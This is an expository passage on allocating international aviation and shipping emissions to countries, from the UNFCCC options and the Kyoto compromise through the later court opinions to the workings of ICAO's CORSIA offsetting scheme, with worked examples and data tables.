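If emissions are assigned to a ship's flag state, the owner can change which country receives them by registering the ship elsewhere. The flag state is the country that registers the ship and whose law governs it on the high seas. Many owners use a flag of convenience, the flag of a country to which they have little other connection, such as Panama or Liberia. Heitmann and Khalilian (2010), in *Accounting for CO2 Emissions from International Shipping*, write that owners register ships abroad mainly to avoid regulation at home. If the Greek owner moved the ship from Panama's register to Liberia's, Liberia would receive the 6,300 tonnes, even though the ship, its engine and its route would stay the same.

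Ships were often registered in one country and owned in another. In 1995 Panama registered 15.0 per cent of the world's cargo fleet, measured by deadweight tonnage (the weight ships can carry), but it was not among the 19 main owning countries the secretariat listed for 1992. Greece led that list with 14.8 per cent, but its register held only 7.2 per cent. Liberia, Cyprus, Singapore, Hong Kong, Turkey and St Vincent and the Grenadines together registered 26.8 per cent, and none of them had joined the convention when the secretariat wrote.

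In 2008, more than two thirds of the world's tonnage still sailed under a flag other than that of the owner's country. According to a 2008 shipping yearbook cited by Heitmann and Khalilian, about 23 per cent of tonnage was on Panama's register, while Greek companies controlled about 16 per cent. In 2015, ships on Panama's register produced about 18 per cent of international shipping emissions, and Greek-owned ships produced about 12 per cent.

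The 1994 paper anticipated that a flag state that tried to regulate might therefore struggle to find anyone to negotiate with, or lose the ships. Basing the count on the company doesn't entirely remove the problem, since a shipowner or airline can also move its headquarters, though that is harder than changing an entry in a register.

A rule based on journeys is harder to avoid, because the ship still has to deliver its cargo, but an extra stop can change the result. Suppose the ship stops in Morocco after burning 90 per cent of its fuel, and the countries at the two ends of each leg split that leg's emissions equally. China then receives 2,835 tonnes, Morocco 3,150 and the Netherlands only 315. The stop would not change the result under a rule based on the cargo's destination, but the data for that rule are worse.

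### What the rules would do to aviation totals

Van Velzen and Wit applied all eight options to international aviation for the Dutch Civil Aviation Authority. They covered 23 countries or groups of countries: the 15 members of the EU at the time, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan, Norway, Switzerland, the United States and part of the former Soviet Union. Official fuel statistics were too incomplete, so the study used a Dutch computer model of world air traffic in 1992. The model distinguished about 19,000 routes between cities and nine types of aircraft, and gave a total of 243 million tonnes of CO2 to divide.

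Several options needed a substitute for data that did not exist:

- **Fuel sales:** they assumed that airlines buy all the fuel for a flight in the country of departure, which leaves out tankering.
- **Airline nationality:** they divided the emissions by the work each country's airlines did, measured in tonnes of paying load times kilometres flown. A passenger with baggage counted as 100 kilograms.
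- **Passenger and cargo journeys:** they used the same measure, with half for the country at each end of the flight.
- **Nationality of passengers and cargo owners:** they found no usable statistics and divided the emissions by gross national product.
- **National space:** they divided the globe into cells of one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude and counted only emissions above land.

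The table gives their results in millions of tonnes of CO2 for selected countries. It leaves out the option based on passenger and cargo journeys, which gave results similar to those for aircraft journeys.

| Country | National emissions | Fuel sale | Airline nationality | Aircraft journey | Passenger or cargo owner | National space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 56.8 | 44.2 | 52.9 | 44.5 | 62.7 | 11.3 |
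| Japan | 12.9 | 18.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 | 37.0 | 2.6 |
| United Kingdom | 6.7 | 16.6 | 20.5 | 16.5 | 10.9 | 3.7 |
| Spain | 2.6 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| Netherlands | 1.9 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Canada | 5.3 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| Former Soviet Union | 36.3 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| All 23 | 155.8 | 155.1 | 171.3 | 155.6 | 200.2 | 67.6 |

The former Soviet Union would receive about 20 times as many emissions under the proportional rule as under fuel sales, because it had heavy industry and few international flights. Assigning emissions to the airline's country gives Spain fewer, since foreign charter companies bring many of its tourists, and the Netherlands more, because its airlines carry so much traffic. Large countries such as Canada receive more when emissions are assigned by airspace, but that rule leaves 128 million tonnes, just over half of the total,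 unassigned because they are emitted over the sea.

Fuel sales and aircraft journeys give almost identical results, but the model makes this likely. The two rules have to agree closely if every aircraft buys its fuel where it takes off and most flights have a similar return flight. For some countries, official fuel statistics differed from the model. They implied 19.5 million tonnes for the United States and 41.1 million for the former Soviet Union, while the model gave 44.2 million and 1.8 million, so for these two countries the choice of data mattered as much as the choice of rule. Van Velzen and Wit suspected that neither country's figures properly separated domestic from international fuel.

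The amounts were small compared with most countries' own emissions. Assigning aviation emissions by fuel sales would have added less than 4 per cent to every country's total except Switzerland's, which would have risen by 7.8 per cent. Assigning them by airline would have raised Switzerland's total by 10 per cent.

### What they would do to shipping totals

For shipping, van Velzen and Wit had worse statistics and tested only the first three options, using 366 million tonnes of CO2 for 1990. Allocating by fuel sales would have given the United States 24 per cent of the total and the Netherlands 9 per cent. The Dutch share was 33.2 million tonnes, equal to a fifth of the country's own emissions. It would have been 2.9 million tonnes under the proportional rule.

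Ship tracking later made it possible to measure the ownership and registry variants. The figures below come from matching 2015 tracking signals with a commercial register of each ship's flag, owner, operator and manager. A ship counts as domestic for the whole year if more than 95 per cent of its signals came from one country's exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. The remaining ships with a known identity emitted 656 million tonnes of CO2. The fuel-sale column comes from IEA statistics, which gave 662 million tonnes. All figures are in millions of tonnes, and "≤" marks an upper limit for a country outside the top 20.

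| Country | Fuel sale | Registry | Owner | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 141 | 47 | 25 | 39 |
| Panama | 12 | 119 | ≤6 | ≤5 |
| Greece | 6 | 18 | 79 | 60 |
| Denmark | ≤6 | 13 | 22 | 39 |
| China | 57 | 61 | 63 | 55 |
| Netherlands | 45 | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| Japan | 14 | 9 | 84 | 68 |
| United States | 54 | 8 | 51 | 50 |

China's figure hardly depends on the rule, because Chinese owners account for 72 per cent of the emissions from ships on its register. Japan's figure depends on it heavily, because 62 per cent of the emissions from Japanese-owned ships come from those under Panama's flag. A fifth rule, based on the company that manages the ship from day to day, gives Greece 81 million tonnes and Japan 65 million, close to the results for owners and operators.

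The differences relative to national emissions are much larger than in aviation. Counting by fuel sales would more than triple Singapore's total. Counting by owner would double Greece's, and counting by operator would double Denmark's. Counting by registry would multiply Panama's total by about 13 and the Marshall Islands' by about 500, increases that no domestic policy could offset. The totals of China and the United States would rise by less than 1 per cent under any of the five rules.

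Under each rule, ten countries would receive between 69 and 75 per cent of the emissions, but which ten depends on the rule. The owner, operator and manager rules each assign more than 70 per cent to members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while the rules based on fuel sales and registries assign more than 60 per cent to countries outside it.

### Owner or operator

Heitmann and Khalilian compared the options by environmental effectiveness, legal feasibility and fairness, and concluded that the emissions should be assigned to the operator's country. They also argued that governments would still face the question of how to assign emissions if they regulated shipping as a single worldwide sector. Governments would want to know what such a scheme would cost their own industries before agreeing to it, and they would have to enforce it afterwards.

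Their choice conflicts with that of the UNFCCC secretariat, which had considered the operator's country the most remote of the three variants. The disagreement is about which company has the most influence over a ship's emissions. The operator decides where the ship goes, and the manager sets its speed and buys its fuel. The owner chooses the ship and its engine, and a ship typically stays in service for about 25 years. The case for the owner's country is stronger if the large reductions have to come from new engines and fuels, while the case for the operator's or manager's country improves if they have to come from ships already at sea, because routes and speeds then matter more.

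The choice would often make no difference. About 74 per cent of ships in international trade had their owner, operator and manager in the same country in 2015, and these ships produced 61 per cent of the emissions. The choice would matter for the rest, including the ship in the example.

For the rule based on a ship's journey, Heitmann and Khalilian cite a study by Faber and colleagues, who used ship movements from six months of 2006. Emissions from ships arriving in a region differed little from those of ships leaving it. If emissions were assigned by destination, Europe would receive 27 per cent, North East Asia 19 per cent and North America 12 per cent. At least for whole regions, the choice between departure and destination may therefore matter less than the choice to use journeys at all.

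### The SBSTA's questions and its choice

The SBSTA had eight questions of its own for judging the options, which the Danish Environmental Protection Agency lists:

1. Could the country control the emissions assigned to it?
2. Could anyone produce sufficiently precise data?
3. Does the method follow the principle that the polluter pays?
4. Is it fair?
5. Does it cover all international emissions?
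6. Does it suit all greenhouse gases?
7. Should the same method apply to aviation and shipping?
8. Does it give a suitable basis for projections?

In December 1996 the SBSTA decided to continue work on five options: no allocation (option 1), or allocation by fuel sale (option 3), nationality (option 4), the vessel's journey (option 5), or the journey of passengers or cargo (option 6). For option 1, it added that governments should recognise the international community's responsibility to deal with the emissions.

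The three options the SBSTA dropped each do badly on at least one question. National space leaves out the high seas. The proportional rule assigns countries emissions from traffic that has nothing to do with them. The third option depends on where passengers come from and who owns the cargo, and nobody had the data to trace this. Practicality alone doesn't explain the SBSTA's choice, because it kept both journey-based options, which the secretariat had marked as less practical, and dropped the proportional rule, which needs almost no data. In 1999 the EU accepted an estimate that countries might need three to five years to set up adequate reporting for the nationality and journey options.

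The questions of fairness and of who counts as the polluter were harder to settle with better statistics. In 2002, the European Commission pointed out that the polluter could be the passenger, the exporter or importer, the transport company or the fuel seller. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency found that assigning emissions by either fuel sales or journeys would give countries outside Annex I more than a third of aviation's emissions, although much of that flying may have served people from Annex I countries. Assigning emissions by airline would return some of them to Annex I, but it would also assign a country with large airlines the emissions from flights that never touched its territory.

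In December 2002, Denmark, which then held the EU presidency, surveyed the member states and the Commission about the options. Six member states and the Commission had replied when the agency wrote its report, and only three of the seven ranked the options. All of them stressed that their views were preliminary. The Commission preferred fuel sales for aviation and journeys for shipping. Spain, considering only aviation, preferred the nationality of the airline. Austria wanted to assign the emissions to airlines and shipping companies instead of countries, with a separate cap for each company.

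## Why governments handed the problem to ICAO and the IMO

A year after the SBSTA narrowed its list to five options, governments met in Kyoto to set emission targets for Annex I countries, but they did not assign bunker emissions to anyone.

### The Kyoto compromise

The conference recorded the outcome in two texts that it adopted together, decision 2/CP.3 and the Kyoto Protocol. The decision recalls the IPCC rule that makes bunker fuels a memo item, and it urges the SBSTA to "further elaborate on the inclusion of these emissions" in countries' overall inventories. Under Article 2.2 of the protocol, Annex I countries "shall pursue limitation or reduction" of greenhouse gases from bunker fuels, "working through" ICAO for aviation and the IMO for shipping. The article excludes gases that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, already controls.

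The EU and New Zealand had proposed text on both sectors, and Switzerland had proposed text on aviation. The EU's version included a tax on aviation fuel. The paragraph disappeared from one draft and came back as part of a compromise. It was now a separate obligation instead of one entry in an optional list of policies, but it no longer mentioned taxation. The other part of the compromise was Switzerland's proposed sentence in decision 2/CP.3 urging the SBSTA to do more work.

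Article 2.2 requires Annex I countries only to try to limit or reduce emissions from bunker fuels, working through ICAO and the IMO. It sets no quantity, base year or deadline, and it has no fallback if the two agencies fail to agree. A country that missed its Kyoto target had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 per cent, but no comparable penalty applied to bunker fuels. ICAO and the IMO have no duties under the article because they are not parties to the protocol. Developing countries have none either, although they vote in both agencies. The United States, which sold about a quarter of the world's ship fuel in 1990, never ratified the protocol.

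Governments soon disagreed about what they had decided. UNFCCC's *International Transportation* (1999) collects the views of six countries and the EU. The United States argued that Kyoto had settled that countries would not add bunker emissions to the totals used for their targets, and that the sentence on bunkers in decision 2/CP.3 only asked for more accurate separate reporting. Switzerland read the same sentence as requiring a decision on allocation, which it wanted at the conference after next. The Swiss reading fits the drafting history better, since Switzerland had proposed the sentence and countries were already supposed to report bunkers separately. But the decision refers to "overall" inventories rather than national totals, which gives the American reading some support.

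### Why Kyoto left the fuel unassigned

One practical obstacle was the lack of a baseline. Most Kyoto targets were percentages of 1990 emissions, and UNFCCC (1999) found that only 25 of 37 Annex I countries had reported separate figures for 1990 CO2 emissions from bunkers. Countries also defined international fuel differently. Hungary and Ireland included all fuel sold to ships and aircraft, while Canada counted fuel sold to foreign-registered ships and aircraft. Still, poor data can't be the whole explanation, because the targets also covered methane and nitrous oxide, for which many inventories were very uncertain.

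Another explanation is that allocation would have put a disproportionate burden on countries with large ports and airports. Bunker emissions typically equalled about 5 per cent of a country's CO2 in 1990, but up to 25 per cent for some countries. A high share would have been a problem mainly if those emissions grew, because a percentage target would also have included them in its baseline.

Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes at home and 25 million from bunkers in 1990, roughly the Dutch proportions, and has to cut its total by 6 per cent, to 117.5 million tonnes. If bunker emissions rise by 13 per cent, as the Dutch figure did in the early to mid-1990s, they reach 28.25 million. That leaves 89.25 million for domestic emissions, which have to fall by almost 11 per cent instead of 6. If bunker emissions started at 5 million tonnes and grew at the same rate, the domestic cut would be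 only 7 per cent.

This gave some countries a reason to object, but it doesn't predict which ones did. Norway wanted to include the fuel in national totals, although its bunker emissions were 57 per cent above their 1990 level in the latest year it had reported. The United States argued against reopening the question, although its bunker emissions were 1 per cent below their 1990 level in its latest reported year. The EU, which included the Netherlands, Belgium and Greece, also wanted to keep allocation as an option.

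New Zealand objected that governments had few tools for influencing these emissions, so action by individual countries was unlikely to work better than the alternatives. This objection is strong against counting fuel where it is sold, since ships can refuel elsewhere, but weaker against rules based on journeys. Norway thought that dividing emissions between the countries of departure and arrival would give governments an incentive to act without distorting competition. The EU, unlike New Zealand, argued that countries might have more reason to agree on international measures if they had to count the emissions.

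For aviation, treaties also restricted the most obvious tool, a fuel tax. The 1944 Chicago Convention, which established ICAO, prevents a country from taxing fuel that is in an aircraft's tanks when it lands and still there when it leaves. If the airliner from Paris reaches Montreal with 5 tonnes of kerosene left, Canada can't tax those 5 tonnes. The convention doesn't stop a country from taxing the fuel an airline buys before departure. But many governments have promised to exempt that fuel too, in the bilateral agreements that give each other's airlines access to routes, and ICAO's policy recommends the exemption. To tax it, a government would have to renegotiate those agreements one by one or limit the tax to flights they don't cover.

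These limits help to explain why a fuel tax was so contentious at Kyoto, but not why governments left the emissions out of national totals. A country could have counted the emissions without taxing the fuel, and met its target by cutting emissions elsewhere or buying credits under the protocol's trading rules. The Chicago Convention also doesn't apply to ships, whose emissions were left out too.

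### Different duties for countries, the same rules for ships

*Left on the High Seas* (Faber and Rensma 2008), a study by the consultancy CE Delft for the campaign group WWF UK, blamed the deadlock mainly on a clash of principles. The UNFCCC is based on "common but differentiated responsibilities": all countries share the problem, but rich countries caused more of it and can afford to do more. Kyoto applied this by setting targets only for Annex I countries. The IMO's rules, by contrast, apply to all ships whatever flag they fly, and port states enforce them even against ships from countries that have not joined the relevant convention. The Chicago Convention likewise requires countries to apply their air regulations to foreign aircraft regardless of nationality.

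Article 2.2 places a duty on rich countries alone but directs them to work through agencies that normally regulate all countries. It contains no rule for reconciling the two principles. In both agencies, many developing countries argued that imposing measures on their ships and aircraft would contradict the climate treaties. Developed countries wanted worldwide rules so that their own carriers would not be disadvantaged.

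Exempting ships registered in developing countries would have removed most of the fleet from the rules. Of the ten largest ship registers that Faber and Rensma list, only Greece's belonged to an Annex I country, and it held about 8 per cent of their combined tonnage. Owners could also have moved the remaining ships to an exempt flag. Yet companies in Annex I countries controlled more than two thirds of the fleet.

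Faber and Rensma tested how closely several measures of shipping followed the size of a country's economy. Economic output accounted for 15 per cent of the variation in registered tonnage and 30 per cent of the variation in owned tonnage, but 75 per cent of the variation in the value of trade. They had too little data to test ships' routes directly, but the trade result suggests that a rule based on routes would come closer to separating rich countries from poor ones than a rule based on flags.

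They proposed two solutions. Countries could have different obligations for different routes, with the same rules for every ship on a route. This would protect poorer countries from higher import costs, but ships might avoid the rules by changing their routes or transferring cargo at sea. Alternatively, all ships could pay the same charge, and developing countries could receive more of the revenue. This would cover more emissions and be harder to avoid, but it would raise the price of some imports in developing countries. Those countries would also need an assurance that paying the charge set no precedent for emissions on land.

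The clash of principles explains the years after Kyoto better than it explains the Kyoto decision itself. In 1997 governments could all accept "working through" the agencies because the phrase did not settle whose ships and aircraft the measures would cover. Governments also negotiated the parts of a solution in different places, which Faber and Rensma identify as a further problem. ICAO and the IMO discussed measures, the SBSTA allocation, and another working group under the climate treaties targets. Countries were reluctant to accept responsibility for emissions without an agreed way to reduce them.

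### The SBSTA from 1999 to 2026

In 1999 Australia, Japan and the United States wanted to delay any decision on allocation until ICAO and the IMO had proposed measures. The United States said that deciding sooner would be "putting the cart before the horse". Australia argued that choosing an allocation rule early would prejudge the policy it was meant to serve.

The EU proposed that governments be ready to choose an allocation rule by 2005, in time for negotiations on the second round of Kyoto targets. It would consider leaving the emissions unassigned if ICAO and the IMO made demonstrable progress. It calculated that growth in international aviation, including warming effects other than CO2, could offset up to half of the cuts that Annex I countries had promised.

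The work on data did make progress for several years. Governments adopted a common reporting format, and ICAO and the IMO organised expert meetings on methods. ICAO's secretariat also cleared up an old error. The UNFCCC's secretariat had attributed 138 million tonnes of fuel to international aviation in 1996, but that figure included domestic flights, which explains why it was so much higher than EDGAR's.

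In May 2005 the SBSTA could not agree on substantial conclusions, and the EU's deadline passed without a decision. The table follows the UNFCCC's *Chronological development under the SBSTA*, except for the last session.

| Sessions | What the SBSTA did |
|---|---|
| 1999–2004 | Worked on reporting, data and methods |
| May 2005 | Failed to agree on substantial conclusions |
| Late 2005–December 2007 | Postponed the item at all five sessions |
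| June 2008 | Agreed to hear from ICAO and the IMO and exchange views |
| December 2008–November 2017 | Noted the agencies' information and invited more at all 19 sessions |
| May 2018–December 2019 | Carried the item forward four times, with no agreed conclusions |
| November 2021 | Deferred the item |
| 2022 | Agreed twice to continue |
| 2023 | Failed twice to conclude |
| June 2024–June 2026 | Agreed to continue at all five sessions |

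At the December 2007 session in Bali, discussion of bunker fuels stopped because governments could not agree on how to consider the item. They had come to plan the talks on what would follow Kyoto's first targets, so this was an obvious time to decide on these fuels. According to UNFCCC's *Emissions from fuel used for international aviation and maritime transport*, seven parties spoke on the item, including one on behalf of the EU. The chair consulted them for a week, reported that he had found no agreement, and proposed moving the item to the next session.

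The parties to the climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule for decisions such as how to allocate these emissions to countries. They work by consensus instead, so a few determined governments can block a decision. Unfinished items then return automatically to the next agenda. A government that prefers no allocation can therefore help prevent one indefinitely without persuading anyone.

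The *COP30 Aviation Report* (2025) by ATAG, an aviation industry group, describes the November 2025 session in Belém. The chair tried to close the item without a discussion, but China asked for one, and it lasted 50 minutes. Only China asked questions about aviation, while the other speakers, including Saudi Arabia, the EU and Australia, concentrated on the IMO's troubled talks the month before. Governments then agreed to hear updates at the next session. ATAG adds that the item had gone smoothly "as always in recent years", which overlooks the two failures in 2023.

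The next session, in June 2026, ended the same way. In two sentences of conclusions, the SBSTA reported that it had continued to consider the matter and would do so again at its 65th session (UNFCCC, 2026). The item is on the agenda for that session, scheduled for 9 to 20 November 2026 (UNFCCC, *SBSTA 65*).

### What national pledges under the Paris Agreement have to cover

The Paris Agreement doesn't mention aviation or shipping. Drafts included a paragraph asking countries to act through ICAO and the IMO, but negotiators removed it before adopting the agreement in December 2015. The older duty in Article 2.2 of the Kyoto Protocol survives because the article has no end date and the protocol is still in force, although the last Kyoto targets ended in 2020.

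Under the Paris Agreement, each country submits its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution. Environmental lawyers and campaigners argue that these pledges must cover international transport. The agreement aims to balance all human emissions with removals in the second half of this century, and it says that developed countries should adopt targets covering their whole economies. They argue that a target for an economy that depends on international flights and ships can't leave out their emissions.

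Those who disagree point to the memo item rule in the IPCC's guidelines and in the agreement's own reporting rules. They also note that the clause on economy-wide targets uses "should", not "shall". In practice, without a common allocation rule, France could count flights by departure while Canada counted them by airline. An Air Canada flight from Paris would then appear in both pledges, and an Air France flight from Montreal would appear in neither.

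The text clearly allows a country to include these emissions. The case that it requires every country to do so is weaker, because it depends on inferring a specific duty from a collective aim and a recommendation, and that duty would conflict with the accounting rules.

### The two court opinions

Two international courts have since given advisory opinions on states' climate duties. These opinions don't bind states as judgments do, but governments and other courts treat them as authoritative statements of the law. Neither court was asked how to allocate bunker emissions.

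In May 2024, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea concluded that human-caused greenhouse gas emissions count as pollution of the marine environment under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. States that have joined the convention must take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control this pollution, and complying with the Paris Agreement alone is not enough. They therefore still have to act on shipping despite the gap in the Paris Agreement.

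The convention also requires states to establish rules for ships through the competent international organisation, in practice the IMO, and requires each flag state to adopt laws for its ships that are at least as effective as those rules. Panama therefore has a duty to regulate the example ship's emissions, even though the fuel appears in Singapore's memo item. A separate provision on pollution through the atmosphere also covers aircraft on a state's register. When states make international rules on pollution from land, they must take the economic capacity of developing countries into account. The article on ships contains no such requirement, which supports the IMO's practice of equal treatment. But the tribunal recognised that what a state must do depends partly on its capabilities and resources.

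In its July 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice found that countries' pledges must contribute adequately to limiting warming to 1.5 °C. It also found that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a particular treaty, requires them to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state can be responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to limit emissions by private companies under its jurisdiction. This makes it harder for a government to argue that nobody is responsible for an emission because no country's total includes it.

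The court added that each state's total contribution to global emissions can be determined scientifically. For bunker fuels, that total also depends on how emissions are assigned to states, which isn't a scientific question. Panama's shipping emissions in 2015, for example, would be about ten times as large if they were based on the ships on its register instead of the fuel it sold.

### Did delegation help or cause delay?

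ICAO and the IMO had technical staff, data and experience writing rules for engines and ships, and nearly all the relevant countries were members. ICAO has 193 member states (ICAO, 2026), several times the number in Annex I. When such an agency adopts a uniform rule, owners have few ways to avoid it by changing flags, and competitors on the same route are treated alike. Both agencies can also decide by vote, which the climate convention's parties can't do on these questions.

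But joining the agency doesn't oblige a country to accept new limits, and a broad membership includes governments that object to them. Before the 2009 Copenhagen summit, the European campaign group Transport & Environment found in *Bunker fuels and the Kyoto Protocol* that almost 12 years of studies and discussions had produced no binding measure in either agency. The group accused ICAO of actively ruling out the most obvious measures and the IMO of concentrating on technical discussion of standards. Even so, it called them the expert bodies for the job and said that campaigners would keep pressing them and turn to Copenhagen only if that failed.

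The charge of complete inaction is now out of date. The IMO did not adopt binding efficiency standards for new ships until 2011, 14 years after Kyoto, and ICAO's members agreed on CORSIA, its offsetting scheme for airlines, in 2016.

It is harder to show that delegation caused the delay. The same governments made no more progress in the SBSTA, and the dispute over the duties of rich and poor countries would have arisen in any forum. But delegation did give opponents of allocation a reason to wait. Australia, Japan and the United States could point to work under way in ICAO and the IMO, while developing countries in those agencies could point to the division of duties in the climate treaties. In 1999 the EU proposed making the agencies' role conditional on progress by a deadline, which would have limited the wait, but the other governments never adopted the deadline.

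## How ICAO's offsetting scheme for airlines works

CORSIA, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation, makes airlines pay for emission cuts elsewhere when emissions on covered routes exceed a baseline. An airline may emit any amount if it buys enough carbon credits. The scheme doesn't add any flight's CO2 to a country's total, so these emissions remain a memo item.

ICAO's Assembly, where its member states meet every three years, set a goal in 2010 of keeping international aviation's net emissions at their 2020 level. It adopted the offsetting scheme, CORSIA, for this purpose on 6 October 2016, according to ABC Color's *Organización de Aviación Civil pide renovar compromiso para reducir las emisiones aéreas* (2026). ICAO's *Annex 16, Volume IV* (2023) to the Chicago Convention contains the detailed rules. ICAO expects a new edition to apply from 1 January 2027,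 according to its April *CORSIA Newsletter* (2026).

### Which state supervises an airline

The annex classifies each flight leg as international or domestic, as inventories do. It assigns each flight to the airline whose three-letter ICAO code appears in the flight plan. If there is no code, the flight is assigned to the company whose operating certificate lists the aircraft, or to the aircraft's owner if no certificate lists it.

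Each airline then answers to one state, normally the one that asked ICAO to register the airline's code. An airline without a code answers to the state that issued its operating certificate, and one with neither answers to the state where it is legally registered. The responsible state approves the airline's monitoring plan, receives its annual emissions report, calculates how much the airline has to offset and enforces that requirement. Another state may help with the administration but can't take over enforcement.

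Airlines must report their emissions if they emit more than 10,000 tonnes of CO2 a year on international flights with aircraft heavier than 5.7 tonnes. Humanitarian, medical and firefighting flights don't count. An airline that emits at least 50,000 tonnes on covered routes has to monitor its actual fuel use on those routes, while one that emits less may use ICAO's estimation tool. An accredited independent verifier checks each report before the state does.

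Supervision by the airline's home state resembles the nationality option on the UNFCCC secretariat's 1996 list, except that the state has to supervise the airline and is not assigned its emissions. An airline gains little by moving to another state, because the formula is the same everywhere. It could get a more lenient supervisor, but the move takes effect only at the start of the next three-year compliance period.

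Uniting Aviation's *Airlines are about to receive their first carbon offsetting requirements* reports that 128 states submitted data for 2024, covering 99 per cent of emissions, and that ICAO estimated the figures for ten more. The October issue of ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter* (2025) gives total emissions as about 597 million tonnes, close to EDGAR's 614 million for international aviation.

### Which routes count

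An airline has to offset emissions only on routes between two states on a list that ICAO updates every year. The same rule applies to every airline on a route, including airlines from countries that don't take part. India, for example, stayed out until the end of 2026, so a European airline's flights to Delhi were exempt until then, while an Indian airline flying between two participating countries would have had to offset those emissions.

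The route rule treats competitors on the same route alike, as the Chicago Convention requires, while still allowing countries to have different obligations. Under this rule, one large country can also remove a good deal of other airlines' traffic from the scheme by staying out. Faber and Rensma proposed a similar rule for ships in 2008.

Participation was voluntary until the end of 2026. From 2027, it is mandatory for every state that had more than 0.5 per cent of the world's international air traffic in 2018, or that was among the largest states that together had 90 per cent. Traffic is measured in revenue tonne-kilometres (one tonne of paying load carried one kilometre). The least developed countries, small island developing states and landlocked developing countries are exempt unless they volunteer.

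| Years | Participation | Baseline | Basis of the obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023, pilot phase | Voluntary | 2019 emissions | Sector's growth |
| 2024–2026, first phase | Voluntary | 85% of 2019 emissions | Sector's growth |
| 2027–2032, second phase | Required above the traffic thresholds | 85% of 2019 emissions | Sector's growth |
| 2033–2035, second phase | Required above the traffic thresholds | 85% of 2019 emissions | 85% sector's growth, 15% airline's own growth |

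Some airlines on covered routes also don't have to offset their emissions. A new airline is exempt for three years or until its annual emissions exceed 0.1 per cent of the sector's 2019 total, whichever comes first. An airline whose obligation adds up to less than 3,000 tonnes over a three-year period doesn't have to offset it.

The number of participating states rose from 88 in 2021 to 130 in 2026 and will reach 134 in 2027, according to the July issue of ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter* (2026) and a fact sheet by the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines. A route is covered only if the states at both ends participate, so the number of states overstates the scheme's coverage. In 2024, covered routes produced about 60 per cent of the CO2 that states reported.

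China was on early lists for the pilot phase but was no longer on them by June 2018, according to Environmental Leader's *China Ditches Pilot Phase of UN Agency’s Aviation Emissions Scheme* (2018). A source told Reuters that its absence might be a negotiating tactic, because China wanted its own offset projects to qualify. China is now due to take part from 2027 to 2029, according to *China to participate in CORSIA for 2027 to 2029*, a brief by the aviation news service CAPA.

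India skipped both voluntary phases to give its airlines more time to expand without the cost of offsetting, according to Financial Express' *India's airlines face new carbon-credit rules in 2027* (2026). It joins on 1 January 2027. Its civil aviation ministry has been preparing a carbon credit mechanism and considering a national registry for sustainable aviation fuel.

The United States remained in the pilot phase when China left, and its aviation regulator told Reuters in 2018 that it would continue to work on implementation. That statement is too old to show what the United States will do in the second phase. Both the United States and Russia have enough international traffic to meet the tests for 2027. ICAO (2025) reported that all member states supported that year's Assembly resolutions on the environment without reservations, for the first time, but such support is weaker evidence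 than a national law that makes airlines buy credits.

The EU supports CORSIA but has also proposed its own wider carbon market for flights, starting in 2029. ICAO opposes this proposal because airlines could pay twice for the same CO2.

### The baseline and the formula

In 2016 ICAO's members chose the average of 2019 and 2020 emissions as the baseline. The pandemic then grounded much of the world's fleet, which would have made the baseline much lower than governments had expected and required airlines to offset much of the rise in emissions as air traffic recovered. In 2020 ICAO switched to 2019 emissions alone for the pilot phase. The 2022 Assembly set the baseline at 85 per cent of 2019 emissions from 2024 onward.

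The *FAQ* (2024) from Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group, attributes the 2020 change to intense industry lobbying. The 85 per cent level partly corrected this. It is stricter than 2019 alone, but the original average would have been even lower if emissions fell by more than 30 per cent in 2020. They almost certainly did, since EDGAR's figure for 2020 is 31 per cent below its figure for 2005, and traffic had grown a great deal in between.

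From 2024 to 2032 an airline's obligation depends on two quantities:

**obligation = airline's covered emissions × sector's growth factor**

**growth factor = (sector's covered emissions − baseline) ÷ sector's covered emissions**

Suppose all airlines together emitted 400 million tonnes on covered routes in 2019. The baseline is 85 per cent of that, or 340 million tonnes. If they now emit 425 million tonnes, they are 85 million above the baseline, and the growth factor is 85 ÷ 425, or 0.20. An airline that emits 2 million tonnes on these routes has to offset 400,000 tonnes, whether its own emissions have risen or fallen since 2019.

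From 2033 to 2035, the formula gives a 15 per cent weight to each airline's own growth above 85 per cent of its 2019 emissions. The table applies both versions of the formula to two airlines that now emit the same amount, with the sector's growth factor still at 0.20.

| | Emissions in 2019 | Emissions now | Obligation until 2032 | Obligation from 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline A | 2 million t | 2 million t | 400,000 t | 385,000 t |
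| Airline B | 1 million t | 2 million t | 400,000 t | 512,500 t |

Until 2032, an established airline that has stopped growing pays as much as a rival that has doubled in size. This favours airlines from countries where aviation is still expanding, which helps explain why individual growth starts to count late and is given so little weight.

Airlines had no offsetting requirements for the pilot phase. Their first were for 2024, for which ICAO (2025) set a growth factor of 0.15405257, revised from 0.159. Flights on covered routes emitted 361.2 million tonnes of CO2 that year, against a baseline of 305.5 million, so airlines have to offset 55.6 million tonnes. Nearly all of this is due to ICAO lowering the baseline after the pilot phase. If the baseline had stayed at the full 2019 level for the same routes, airlines would have to offset only 1.7 million tonnes.

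ICAO recalculates the baseline whenever the list of participating states changes, so that new routes add to both the baseline and the emissions it is subtracted from. Its timetable set a deadline of 31 October 2026 for the 2025 growth factor.

Airlines can reduce their obligation by buying eligible fuels, such as those made from waste oils. Under the annex, the reduction equals the tonnes of fuel multiplied by 3.16 and by the percentage by which the fuel's life-cycle emissions fall below those of ordinary kerosene. A thousand tonnes of fuel with 70 per cent lower emissions therefore reduces the obligation by 2,212 tonnes of CO2. The airline needn't burn this fuel itself, because airports store it mixed with kerosene. The airline claims the reduction using purchase and blending records, and must declare that it hasn't claimed the same batch under another scheme.

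### Eligible units and the host country's accounts

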